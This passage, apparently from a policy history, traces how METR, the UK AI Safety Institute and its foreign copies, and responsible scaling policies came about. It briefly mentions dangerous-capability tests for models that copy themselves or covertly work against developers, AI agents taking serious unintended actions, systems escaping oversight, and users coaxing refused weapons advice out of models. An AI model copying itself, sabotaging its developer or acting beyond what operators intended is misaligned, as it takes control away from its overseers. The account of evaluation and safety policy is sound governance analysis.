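Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two groups seemed free to talk to staff. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell the company before any substantive conversation. This rule may well deter employees who have something embarrassing to report. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more people and that it expects the relationships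 to deepen.

METR's first report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), shows how much these limits can matter. Published on 5 November, it concerned one of the nine capabilities on the 2023 list, building other AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration. But METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative about the risk.

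In October Anthropic had said it could require redactions only within narrow categories fixed in advance, though narrow categories can still contain most of what matters. The chair of a House of Commons committee wrote to Anthropic about the report on 27 November. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's UK and Ireland business, answered a week later that the company could not provide the omitted material, because it was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify. The reason is reasonable, since a report that sped up every rival would also do harm. But without the omitted material, Parliament has to trust METR's judgement on a question that METR itself considers very uncertain.

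METR can at least say when a redaction affects its conclusions, and it can disagree in public. Reviewing the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and expected Anthropic to revise the public version. In November, METR reviewed the same section of Anthropic's August report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

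A disagreement between the evaluator and the developer has no automatic consequence. The developer sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it and what to do next, while the evaluator can only publish its opinion. Shevlane and colleagues had imagined auditors whose approval might be needed before a risky training run could go ahead.

### How much the researchers originated

Companies were already trying to make their models misbehave before ARC Evals tested GPT-4. Anthropic published a large study of this practice, called red-teaming, in 2022, and OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to examine GPT-4, some of whom tested its use in cyberattacks and in buying chemicals. Security firms have used similar methods for decades, breaking into their clients' networks to find weaknesses, and the American institute took its 40 problems for o1 from past hacking competitions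 for humans.

Tests for hacking and weapons capabilities would probably have come within a year or so without AI strategy researchers, because companies did not want bad publicity and governments had laboratories with many staff working on weapons risks. There was little commercial demand for tests of whether a model can copy itself or covertly work against its developer, and the people who built the early versions were mostly worried about losing control of AI. Without them, these tests might well have arrived several years later.

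The researchers also deserve much of the credit for the idea that an independent nonprofit should examine a model before its release and publish its findings. METR later proposed the company policies that tie safeguards to test results. The proposal was credible because METR's evaluators had tried the tests on real models and knew how they failed.

Model testing is a stronger counterexample to Green-Lowe's complaint than the compute thresholds are, because developers now spend money and staff time on tests they did not run before. It is less clear-cut, though, because much of the credit belongs to technical work rather than strategy research. ARC Evals built a test, ran it on the most advanced model of the day and let OpenAI publish the result. The paper making the general case for such testing came later. Employees of the companies that would have to adopt the testing helped write that paper.

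## The founding of the UK Frontier AI Taskforce and AI Safety Institute

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests frontier models and studies their risks. Britain opened the first one on 2 November 2023. It had begun that spring as a taskforce whose main job was to build the country's own AI capability and bring AI into public services. About eight weeks after the taskforce received its funding, ministers were describing it as a safety research team, and most of the argument over who deserves credit concerns those eight weeks.

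### From British models to safety research

Until 2023, British ministers had no plans for the government to test AI models. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history written at GovAI, describes a policy of leaving existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. The national AI strategy of September 2021 covered existential risk in three paragraphs on the last of its 62 pages, as Spiked (2023) later noted with approval.

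OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a few weeks after Rishi Sunak became Prime Minister. In a March 2023 white paper, his government said it would be premature to regulate foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. The same month it announced a taskforce to work on them.

The taskforce received £100 million on 24 April. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt* set out a largely industrial plan. The money was for computing infrastructure and for buying AI for public services, with the first pilots due within six months. Ministers also said they wanted Britain to set a global standard for AI safety, but by safety they mostly meant reliability, which would persuade businesses and the public to adopt the technology.

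In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came to Downing Street. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Sunak surprised them by turning from economic opportunities to risks. He asked why they had signed a statement that compared the risk from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He also got each of them to agree to let the taskforce test new models before release.

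TIME places the meeting about three weeks before Sunak's speech on 12 June, but the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, didn't publish the statement until 30 May. Either Sunak had heard about the statement in advance or TIME's two sources conflated separate events. TIME also says Sunak invited the three men to a summit his government was already planning, whereas Ritchie and colleagues write that the three argued Britain could lead one.

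Sunak announced the summit in June. In a speech on 12 June, he said the three companies would give Britain "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. On 18 June the government named Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, as the taskforce's chair. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* listed safety research in the run-up to the summit as a key focus for the coming months. The list of aims still included British capability, but well below safety, and no longer included the public-service pilots.

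On 7 September Hogarth published the taskforce's first progress report, the UK government's *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023), and gave the team that name. When he arrived in June, the technology department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of it and had paused a PhD to join in April. Eleven weeks later, by Hogarth's count, the team had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI.

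The summit took place on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre. In October, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak wanted other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". Some Conservatives objected to inviting China, but his team thought an agreement without China would mean far less. China attended and was one of the 29 signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, along with the United States and the European Union. In the declaration, which created no legal duties, they recognised particular risks from frontier AI, including in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and agreed that countries needed to work together on safety.

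Governments and developers also agreed at Bletchley to cooperate on testing, though Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.’s AI Safety Summit*, noted that Sunak gave few details about access. On the summit's second day, Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute, still chaired by Hogarth. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described the institute's mission as preventing surprise to Britain and humanity from rapid advances in AI. Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the taskforce's original work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening British capability would stay in the department as ordinary policy functions rather than move to the institute.

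### The Vaccine Taskforce as a model

In 2020 the government had put a venture capitalist, Kate Bingham, in charge of a small team that bought Covid vaccines quickly. Ministers copied the arrangement for AI. They chose an outsider from the investment world, had him report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, and gave him delegated authority to make decisions without the usual rounds of approval. Sunak also released Ollie Ilott, a senior official in his private office, to run the AI team.

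The taskforce's freedom mostly meant that it could move quickly. It remained part of the technology department, whose top civil servant answered for its spending, and the Treasury's normal controls applied. The comparison with vaccines was also imperfect. James Phillips, a former Downing Street adviser, pointed out in The Spectator's *Mind games* (2023) that everyone knew what the Vaccine Taskforce was for, whereas governments did not even agree that AI was a big risk.

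Hiring was easier than AI companies' salaries would suggest. Hogarth took no salary, and in TIME's *Ian Hogarth* (2023) he said a community of researchers had been waiting for a chance to do this kind of public service. The first recruits included people from DeepMind, Microsoft and two American safety nonprofits. According to TIME, Jade Leung, who had worked on AI governance at Oxford, took a big pay cut in October when she left OpenAI to become the institute's chief technology officer. The institute had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart and priority use of new British supercomputers.

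Sunak's officials had agreed with the AI companies on the phrase "early or priority access" to models, but not on what it meant. TIME reports that the officials then asked for the models' weights, a company's most valuable secret. The companies refused, since sharing the weights with one government would make it hard to refuse others. Officials soon found that they could run their tests through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

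A company could still watch the tests and adjust its model to pass them. Under the eventual compromise, the companies kept no logs of the government's tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers put no classified information into the models. To find out whether a model could help with a dangerous virus, they could ask about a harmless one that required the same skills.

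No law required any of this, and a company could withdraw at any time, so officials thought it more important to stay on good terms with the companies than to press them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that such a relationship was hard to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". In February 2024 the government accepted that all countries would eventually want binding rules for the most capable models, but it proposed none for the time being.

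### What researchers had already proposed

The earliest detailed proposal was *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, an August 2021 paper by Jess Whittlestone, then at Cambridge, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. It argued that AI kept surprising governments because they had no regular information about it. Ministers track inflation and road traffic, but when they needed to know something about AI, they called in a few experts. The paper proposed both measurement, which reduces uncertainty about a question, and monitoring, which means repeating the measurement to see changes.

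They wanted governments to test deployed systems for bias and other faults, follow progress on research benchmarks, and watch where companies were using large amounts of compute. They argued that governments should do the central work themselves, partly to build up staff who understood the technology and could advise other departments. They predicted that companies would otherwise pay for measurement that served their own interests. They also thought a new measurement body might fail because it was poorly connected to policymakers, so they suggested starting with small pilots for officials who had a clear need.

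Britain built a technical team inside government, and having it report to the Prime Minister largely removed the worry about connections. In other respects the institute looks different from what the paper proposed. Most of the paper's examples concern facial recognition, faked videos and robotics, with longer-term risks in the background. In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark explain that they expected governments to study what any customer could buy, and were not asking for privileged access to companies' internal technology. Pre-release access made the British institute unusual. Clark later said, in a remark that Ritchie and colleagues quote, that two years earlier he would have expected a government body for pre-release testing to go "extraordinarily wrong".

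There are still links between the paper and the taskforce. In their acknowledgements, Whittlestone and Clark thank Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who helped to design the taskforce in the spring of 2023, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was at the Downing Street meeting. When the institute opened, Amodei welcomed it by saying that governments needed the capacity "to measure and monitor" AI models, the same phrase the 2021 paper used for its own proposal.

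In process-tracing terms, the paper passes a hoop test, because one of the taskforce's designers knew the idea well before he started. Amodei's wording shows that the idea was current at Anthropic, where Clark worked, but not that any official took it from there. Other similarities are even weaker evidence of influence. The paper warned about companies marking their own work, and in 2023 Hogarth and Sunak both complained about companies marking their own homework, but British politicians make this complaint about many industries.

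A rival source, the AI Council, was much closer to ministers. This panel of outside experts advised the government, and in December 2022 it had sent a memo urging the government to build national capability in foundation models. Its briefing *The UK foundation models opportunity* (April 2023) listed seven functions for that capability. The first was a "proving ground" for rigorously testing what the models could and could not do before deployment. This is closer to the institute than the 2021 paper is, although the Council was thinking about accuracy and reliability more than catastrophe. The two sources are not fully independent, since Whittlestone and Clark thank Tabitha Goldstaub, who worked on the briefing.

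That April, Hogarth published an essay in the *Financial Times* about the corporate race towards "God-like" AI, which he thought could at worst destroy the human race. He had also signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models larger than GPT-4. The essay probably mattered most because it helped him get the job of leading the taskforce, whether or not he intended that. By appointing someone who had published such views, the government largely decided what the taskforce was for.

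*A New National Purpose* (Blair and Hague, 2023) called on 13 June for a national laboratory named Sentinel to research and test safe AI. Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and Hague, a former Conservative leader, gave the idea support from both main parties, but the report came out a day after Sunak announced the access deal. It also recommended that the taskforce report to the Prime Minister, which it already did, jointly with the Technology Secretary. James Phillips, who wrote the report with Macon-Cooney and others, had worked in Downing Street, so officials may have heard the argument earlier in private.

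Several researchers then joined or advised the taskforce. Paul Christiano, who had founded the Alignment Research Center, and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio sat on its advisory board. ARC Evals, which had tested GPT-4 before its release, became a partner, as did Jeff Alstott's team at RAND. They shaped the taskforce's work, but most arrived after its purpose had changed. The exception was Rajkumar, who arrived before the change. Hogarth credits him with influencing many of the government's efforts on safety, though in a report that also advertised for recruits.

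### Other reasons Britain acted

ChatGPT largely explains why Britain had a taskforce, but not why it turned to safety. Ministers had already been thinking about ChatGPT for five months when they announced their plan in April, and that plan was industrial.

The public warnings fit the timing better. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, left Google that spring to speak freely about the dangers, and the one-sentence statement on extinction followed on 30 May. These warnings gave Sunak a reason to worry, but the statement contained no policy. Testing was an available policy and easy to ask for, since OpenAI had already let ARC Evals test GPT-4.

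Sunak also wanted an international role for Britain after Brexit. He said he wanted the country to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation, and Heale reported in *The Spectator* that some of Sunak's staff saw political wins in technology. In 2018, a House of Lords committee had proposed holding a global AI summit in London by the end of 2019. A testing institute suited these ambitions because it let Britain lead without a large AI industry and did not require Sunak to regulate, which he said he would not rush to do.

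Clifford is harder to classify because he may have carried the research into government as well as being a cause in his own right. He had commented on a draft of the 2021 paper, and he was advising ministers during the weeks when the taskforce's purpose changed. TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) says he was on first-name terms with the heads of the leading AI companies, helped design the taskforce and led the negotiations at Bletchley. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits de Zoete, another adviser, with leading Britain's approach to the summit and setting up the institute, so both men may have been necessary.

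### The charge of a narrow network

Just before the summit, some journalists argued that a small group had captured British policy. Byline Times' *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023) made the main case, based on research by The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit. Much of the article concerned effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety.

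Byline Times reported that David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher working with the taskforce, had received about $2.3 million from funders in the movement. Christiano had been a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy when it gave $30 million to OpenAI, his employer at the time. Two founders of DeepMind had invested in Clifford's company. The article concluded that talk of future catastrophe helped large companies by drawing attention away from the harm they were already doing. In December Spiked made a similar but cruder complaint about politicians recruited into an "elite cult".

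The technology department did not reply to Byline Times. It had already said that its normal conflict-of-interest rules applied to appointments, and Hogarth had agreed to sell his stakes in companies that built foundation models or tools for making them safe. On the choice of subject, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind told reporters that nobody should wait until the eve of human-level AI to discuss its risks, according to ITPro Today. The government also said the institute would study bias and misinformation, but when ministers renamed it in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias, as Fortune (2025) reported.

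The critics were right that the same people kept appearing as funders, researchers and advisers. They had less evidence that these people served the companies. Hogarth had publicly called for slowing the race down, and his officials asked for the companies' most valuable secrets. Only two of the advisory board's first seven members, Bengio and Christiano, were AI researchers, while three came from national security and one was a family doctor. But the result, voluntary testing with no regulation, did suit the companies. Phillips, who wanted the government to take these risks more seriously, also warned that companies might end up writing their own tests.

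Gill, in *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off*, thought Sunak could point to real successes from the summit, and Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, called it a major diplomatic breakthrough. Both judged the summit by its results, which doesn't address the complaint about who attended.

### Lag and credit

The lag can be measured to 18 June 2023, when ministers gave the taskforce its safety role, or to 2 November 2023, when they opened the permanent institute.

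| Starting point | Date | Time to the safety role | Time to the institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whittlestone and Clark | August 2021 | About 1 year 10 months | About 2 years 2 months |
| AI Council briefing | April 2023 | About 2 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Hogarth's essay | April 2023 | About 2 months | 6 to 7 months |
| Blair and Hague | 13 June 2023 | 5 days | Under 5 months |

The general idea that a government should employ its own people to measure AI is rightly dated to August 2021, but the paper published then explicitly excluded the testing of unreleased models. Shevlane and colleagues set out the case for testing models for extreme risks only in May 2023, the month in which Sunak obtained his access deal. Research and government therefore moved at almost the same time on testing unreleased models, and it is hard to show that the published idea came first.

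The institute has had a clearer effect on what companies do. Companies gave a government access to unreleased models, which none had agreed to do before, and by January 2025 the institute had tested 16 models, at least three of them before launch. It often keeps its findings private, so outsiders can't tell how often a company changed a model because of them.

Britain would almost certainly have set up an AI taskforce in 2023 without any strategy research, so the research deserves little credit for the £100 million and more for how the government spent it. Without people who had already thought about testing and were ready to join, Sunak could still have held a summit, but the taskforce would probably have stayed closer to its April plan, and a British testing body might have come a year or so later. If that guess is right, most of the credit goes to the researchers who advised or joined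 the taskforce, and a smaller share to the 2021 paper.

Green-Lowe could fairly point out that Sunak heard the argument through open letters, chief executives and well-connected advisers. None of these people was a professional lobbyist for AI safety, but several acted as advocates. The policy also stopped short of the law Green-Lowe wants. Before it won the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models. Ritchie and colleagues noted that it had not passed any a year after the election.

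## How AI safety institutes spread to other countries and changed

Britain opened its AI safety institute in November 2023. Within thirteen months the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and the European Union each had a public body doing some of the same work, and all seven belonged to an international network. Britain and the United States have since dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, and the United States has renamed its institute twice.

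### Copying at summits

Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, announced the American institute in London on 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit began. The Commerce Department put it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and methods of measurement. Sunak had revealed his plan for a British institute six days earlier, so American officials had almost certainly been preparing theirs before he spoke. They also had a domestic reason to create one, because Biden's executive order of 30 October required NIST to write guidelines for testing models.

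The later institutes look more like copies. Japan opened one in February 2024 inside an agency that promotes information technology. Singapore made an existing university research centre its institute in May, when leaders met in Seoul for a second summit. Canada opened its institute that November, nine days before the network first met in San Francisco, and South Korea opened one six days after the meeting. This timing is consistent with governments wanting something to announce.

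The mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), dated 21 November, lists ten members. Seven had a safety institute or an equivalent, and the other three were Australia, France and Kenya. Governments could therefore join before they had an institute. France set up its institute two months later, and Australia announced one a year later.

The European Commission created the EU's AI Office to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, and would have done so even if the Bletchley summit had never happened. It is the only one of these bodies with real power over developers.

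The American budget in the table comes from ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), which puts it at about an eighth of the British one.

| Body | Began | Size | Power over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | About $80 million a year; more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; companies give access voluntarily |
| US centre at NIST | November 2023 | $10 million a year | None; voluntary agreements with five companies by May 2026 |
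| EU AI Office | Early 2024 | More than 125 staff in 2025 | Can demand documents and test models; since August 2026 the Commission can fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover |
| Canadian institute | November 2024 | C$50 million over five years | None |
| Japanese, Singaporean and South Korean institutes | February to November 2024 | Small teams inside existing agencies or research centres | None; South Korea's AI law recognises its institute, but a ministry enforces the law |

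### Two new names in 2025

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers dropped bias from its work and added a team on criminal uses of AI, run jointly with the Home Office.

The American institute changed more. On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Donald Trump's commerce secretary, turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking, biological threats and chemical weapons. It would also assess foreign AI systems, look for hidden backdoors in them, and resist what Lutnick considered burdensome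 regulation by other governments. His list of risks does not mention that developers might lose control of a model.

Commentators disagreed about how much the change mattered. Carvao (2025), writing at the Harvard Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competition. Chris MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name, with support from both parties. He works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wanted the institute to survive, so he had a reason to emphasise continuity.

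### What the American centre tests and publishes

The record since then supports MacKenzie on testing and Carvao on public accountability.

Under its original name, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and that December it published the results of testing OpenAI's o1 jointly with the British institute. According to MeriTalk, the centre later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards, and specialists from other agencies could take part. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. The total may include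 work from before the renaming, so it doesn't measure growth, but the new agreements with three of the largest developers show that the centre remained active.

The centre's publications changed sooner than its testing. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The evaluation was useful, and it also suited an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

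Keeping some results secret is defensible, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into networks could help an attacker. The British institute also withholds many of its findings. But Americans outside government now have very little way to tell whether the centre's tests are any good or whether officials act on them.

The centre's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News reported that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the staff to report informally to a White House office. Being closer to the president could both bring the centre more money, as some think, and let political appointees soften its findings to please the industry, as critics fear.

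The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name presumably follows from a September order in which Trump told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). Unlike the 2025 change, it seems unrelated to the centre's work.

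Meanwhile the White House has been making its own arrangements with companies. In August it completed a voluntary framework for testing how well models can hack, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). It had not published the framework by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House later refused to give key documents to the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them and thought it had a deal.

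On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on safety practices at the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If those auditors do serious work, they may make up for some of what the government no longer publishes. But the companies will be their clients, a conflict of interest that government testing was supposed to avoid.

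### Britain and the network since the renaming

The British institute was also renamed, but it fared much better. It still tests what new models can do without human direction and publishes some results, including those of its April 2026 test of Claude Mythos Preview. In May it reported that the length of the hacking tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, a more than fivefold increase each year. The newest models were well above that trend.

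Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, cited the finding when he explained the government's plans to Parliament as AI minister that September. This is close to what Whittlestone and Clark had in mind in 2021, because a government team repeated a measurement over about a year and a half and a minister used the trend. Narayan also disclosed that the institute was among the organisations whose AI agents had recently taken serious actions that their operators did not intend, so testing dangerous models evidently carries some risk.

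These incidents brought the institute more money but no new powers. The government promised it an extra £120 million in the October 2026 budget, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. That is roughly two years of its existing funding. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) says ministers will consider using a cyber security bill to deal with serious AI incidents and near misses, including cases in which a system escapes human oversight. They were still only exploring this in October, and the plan would not let the institute force a company to share a model.

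The network also changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. Its founding statement had said that the institutes would help people understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest ways to reduce them. The British government's announcement of the new name, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), puts more emphasis on the science of measurement and on the public trust that would help businesses adopt AI. The 2021 paper also used the word "measurement", though governments probably chose it because it is uncontroversial.

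In 2026 the members met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on good practice, which they wrote for outside evaluators. A summary by Britain's AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), says the guidance covers how to choose tests, draw out a model's full ability, keep records and make results comparable. Results are hard to compare because two institutes can give the same model very different scores if one allows it more computing time or better tools. A government that relies on another country's result therefore needs to know the conditions of the test.

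Several members also wrote their own papers. Singapore's institute examined how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it, and the French one discussed what to test first when time and money are short. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as they safely can but hold back things like weapons-related test questions and methods for defeating safeguards. By then, the American member had reportedly been told to stop publishing.

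### Who deserves credit for the copies

If strategy research brought the British institute forward by a year, and Canada then copied Britain, the research also brought the Canadian institute forward by up to a year, even if no Canadian official had read it. On this view, the main benefit of an early example is that others copy it. Before 2023 nobody knew whether AI companies would let a government test unreleased models, and even Clark had expected such a body to go badly wrong. Once Britain had shown that companies would allow it, other governments could skip most of the debate.

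Both institutes also continued after a change of government. Labour kept the British institute after it won the 2024 election. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, but his administration kept the American institute and later expanded its agreements.

Still, the copies have small budgets. Canada's C$50 million over five years is about US$7 million a year. Together with the American institute's $10 million, that is about a fifth of the British budget. If credit is measured by spending alone, counting both copies in full would therefore add only a fifth to the credit for the British original. Spending understates the American institute's importance, since most of the leading developers are American and it can bring in government weapons specialists. But it is also the copy that officials were most likely to have created without a British example.

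The less flattering explanation is that the model spread because it required little of governments or companies. A president or prime minister could announce an institute at a summit without passing a law, and companies gave up only what they had agreed to. OpenAI has urged American policymakers to give the centre more money and support. That may be sincere, and voluntary testing is useful to a company that wants advice from government specialists, but companies rarely lobby for a regulator they fear. The one body that can impose fines took about three years of legislation to create, and no other government gave its institute similar powers.

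This second explanation fits the later institutes better because it accounts for their timing, their small budgets and why some governments joined the network before they had anyone to do the testing. Research therefore deserves some credit for the British institute, a little for the American one (mostly through the people who went to work there), and very little for the others. Green-Lowe could cite the American centre's history in support of his preference for legislation, since the administration was able to stop its public reports without a vote in Congress.

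## If-then commitments, from a research proposal to the Seoul summit

Testing a model for dangerous capabilities does little good unless somebody has decided what to do about a bad result. An if-then commitment states in advance that if a model shows a specified dangerous capability, the developer must have specified safeguards in place or stop. ARC Evals, the group that tested GPT-4, published the idea in September 2023. Eight months later, sixteen companies promised at a summit in Seoul to write similar policies.

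### One commitment from start to finish

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, gives the clearest worked example in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024). He imagines a model that could replace an expert adviser on biological or chemical weapons. The Carnegie Endowment published the paper on 13 September 2024, nearly four months after the Seoul summit, so it explained the idea to newcomers rather than launching it. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues had already used the term "if-then commitment" in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which *Science* published in May 2024. Earlier writers had mostly spoken of "responsible scaling".

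A model crosses his threshold if its advice would give someone with a college education but no relevant expertise a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a weapon that causes a catastrophe. This person has perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend.

Nobody can test this directly without making weapons. Developers could instead compare how novices do with and without the model on harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty. But most start by asking the model questions about biology and chemistry, and need to test further only if it does well.

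The example requires two safeguards because people could get the advice in two ways. A user might coax it out of the public product, so the company may release the model only in a form that reliably withstands determined attempts to extract it. Someone might also steal the weights and train away the model's refusals, so the company must store the weights where terrorists are very unlikely to reach them. Publishing the weights would defeat both safeguards, though Karnofsky leaves open whether the benefits of open models could sometimes outweigh the risk.

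If the company has secured the weights but can't stop users from bypassing the model's refusals, it may keep the model but not release it. If it can't secure the weights either, it should not even store the model, which in practice means halting training before the model becomes that capable.

The company therefore needs a warning before its model reaches the threshold. Anthropic (2023) set out a procedure for this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model that could give serious help with weapons would require level 3 safeguards. Anthropic planned to test its models every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute (its training compute, adjusted upwards for better methods) had grown fourfold. It aimed for the tests to trigger while a model would still need six times more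 effective compute to become dangerous.

A model that narrowly avoided triggering one test could grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the danger by a factor of 6 ÷ 4, or 1.5. If Anthropic had tested only after every eightfold increase, a model could have passed the danger point between tests. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knew how to measure the distance to a capability that no model had yet shown, so the factor of six was more a goal than a measured margin.

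If a test triggered before the required security was ready, Anthropic's staff would pause training and find out whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, they would write better tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to being dangerous, training would stay paused until the security was in place. If the model was already dangerous, they would lock down its weights at once and call in the chief executive to consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

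Anthropic said it might loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. ARC Evals suggested a broader exception for developers whose competitors were taking similar risks. A developer using it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe, a requirement presumably meant to discourage companies from using the exception.

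### From Anthropic to the summit

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, published the research proposal behind it, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. METR asked each developer to set out five things: the capabilities it could not handle safely, the protections it relied on, its tests, its response if a model went past the limits, and how outsiders could check that it kept these commitments.

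Both Anthropic and ARC Evals trace the idea to people outside the company, although the dates suggest that the company had it first. When Anthropic announced its policy, it credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. ARC Evals in turn credited Paul Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on framing and language. The idea had evidently circulated in private before either document appeared. Anthropic's acknowledgement is nearly conclusive evidence of where the idea came from, although a company gains something by associating its policy with respected outsiders.

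British officials also heard about the idea early. ARC Evals wrote that it had been consulting several parties, and in a footnote it cited public remarks by Anthropic, a California state senator and Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary. In September Donelan asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI published theirs on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*.

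On the same day, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), which listed nine practices. Six came from the promises that companies had made at the White House in July. Officials added "responsible capability scaling" and put it at the top of the list. A company following it would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards at each one and prepare to pause if the safeguards were not ready. The central idea of ARC Evals' post thus appeared in an official document a month later, though the government stressed that adoption was voluntary.

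Donelan put the idea on the Bletchley agenda for developers. A week after the summit she told the House of Commons that she often called it "a kind of smoke alarm", as Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records. An RSP does more than a smoke alarm, because it also commits the company to act on the warning. According to the UK Parliament transcript, she also told a committee of MPs that the government planned no AI bill in that session. Britain would therefore have only voluntary commitments for a while.

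OpenAI published a "beta" version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas of risk, one of which was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would develop it further only if it rated high or lower.

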